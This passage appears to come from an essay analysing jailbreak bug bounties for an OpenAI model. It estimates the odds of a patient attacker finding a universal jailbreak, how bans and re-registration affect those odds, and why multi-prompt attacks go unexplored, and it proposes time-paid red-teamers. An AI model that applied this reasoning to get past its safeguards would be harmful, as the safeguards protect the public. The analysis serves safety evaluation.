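The prize determines how long a sensible participant keeps looking, but not how long an attacker does. If the hypothetical researcher gives up after 200 hours, she has had a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If an attacker has the same skill and a fresh 5% chance every 200 hours, his chance of finding one within 2,000 hours is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A participant who worked full time for all 90 days of the GPT-5.5 bounty would have managed only about 500 hours.

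Bans lower the attacker's chance of success. If OpenAI had a one-in-five chance of permanently stopping him after each unsuccessful 200 hours, his overall chance would fall from 40% to about 19%, assuming he couldn't return under another name. These numbers are invented too, but they show how much his chance depends on account enforcement.

The rule for winning also gives participants little reason to explore attacks that use several prompts or a long conversation, even if they think these are the more realistic danger. A participant who does find one has some reason to report it, because OpenAI might pay, while an attacker would keep it secret.

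Participants have an advantage too, because they know exactly which questions they must get answered and never have to make the answers work in a laboratory. A bounty can therefore overstate one danger and miss another.

OpenAI could better simulate a patient attacker by paying testers for their time instead of their results. The biologists it hired before GPT-5's release worked about 20 hours each. A few testers on contracts of several months could pursue slow attacks and combinations of prompts without worrying that a rival would finish first.
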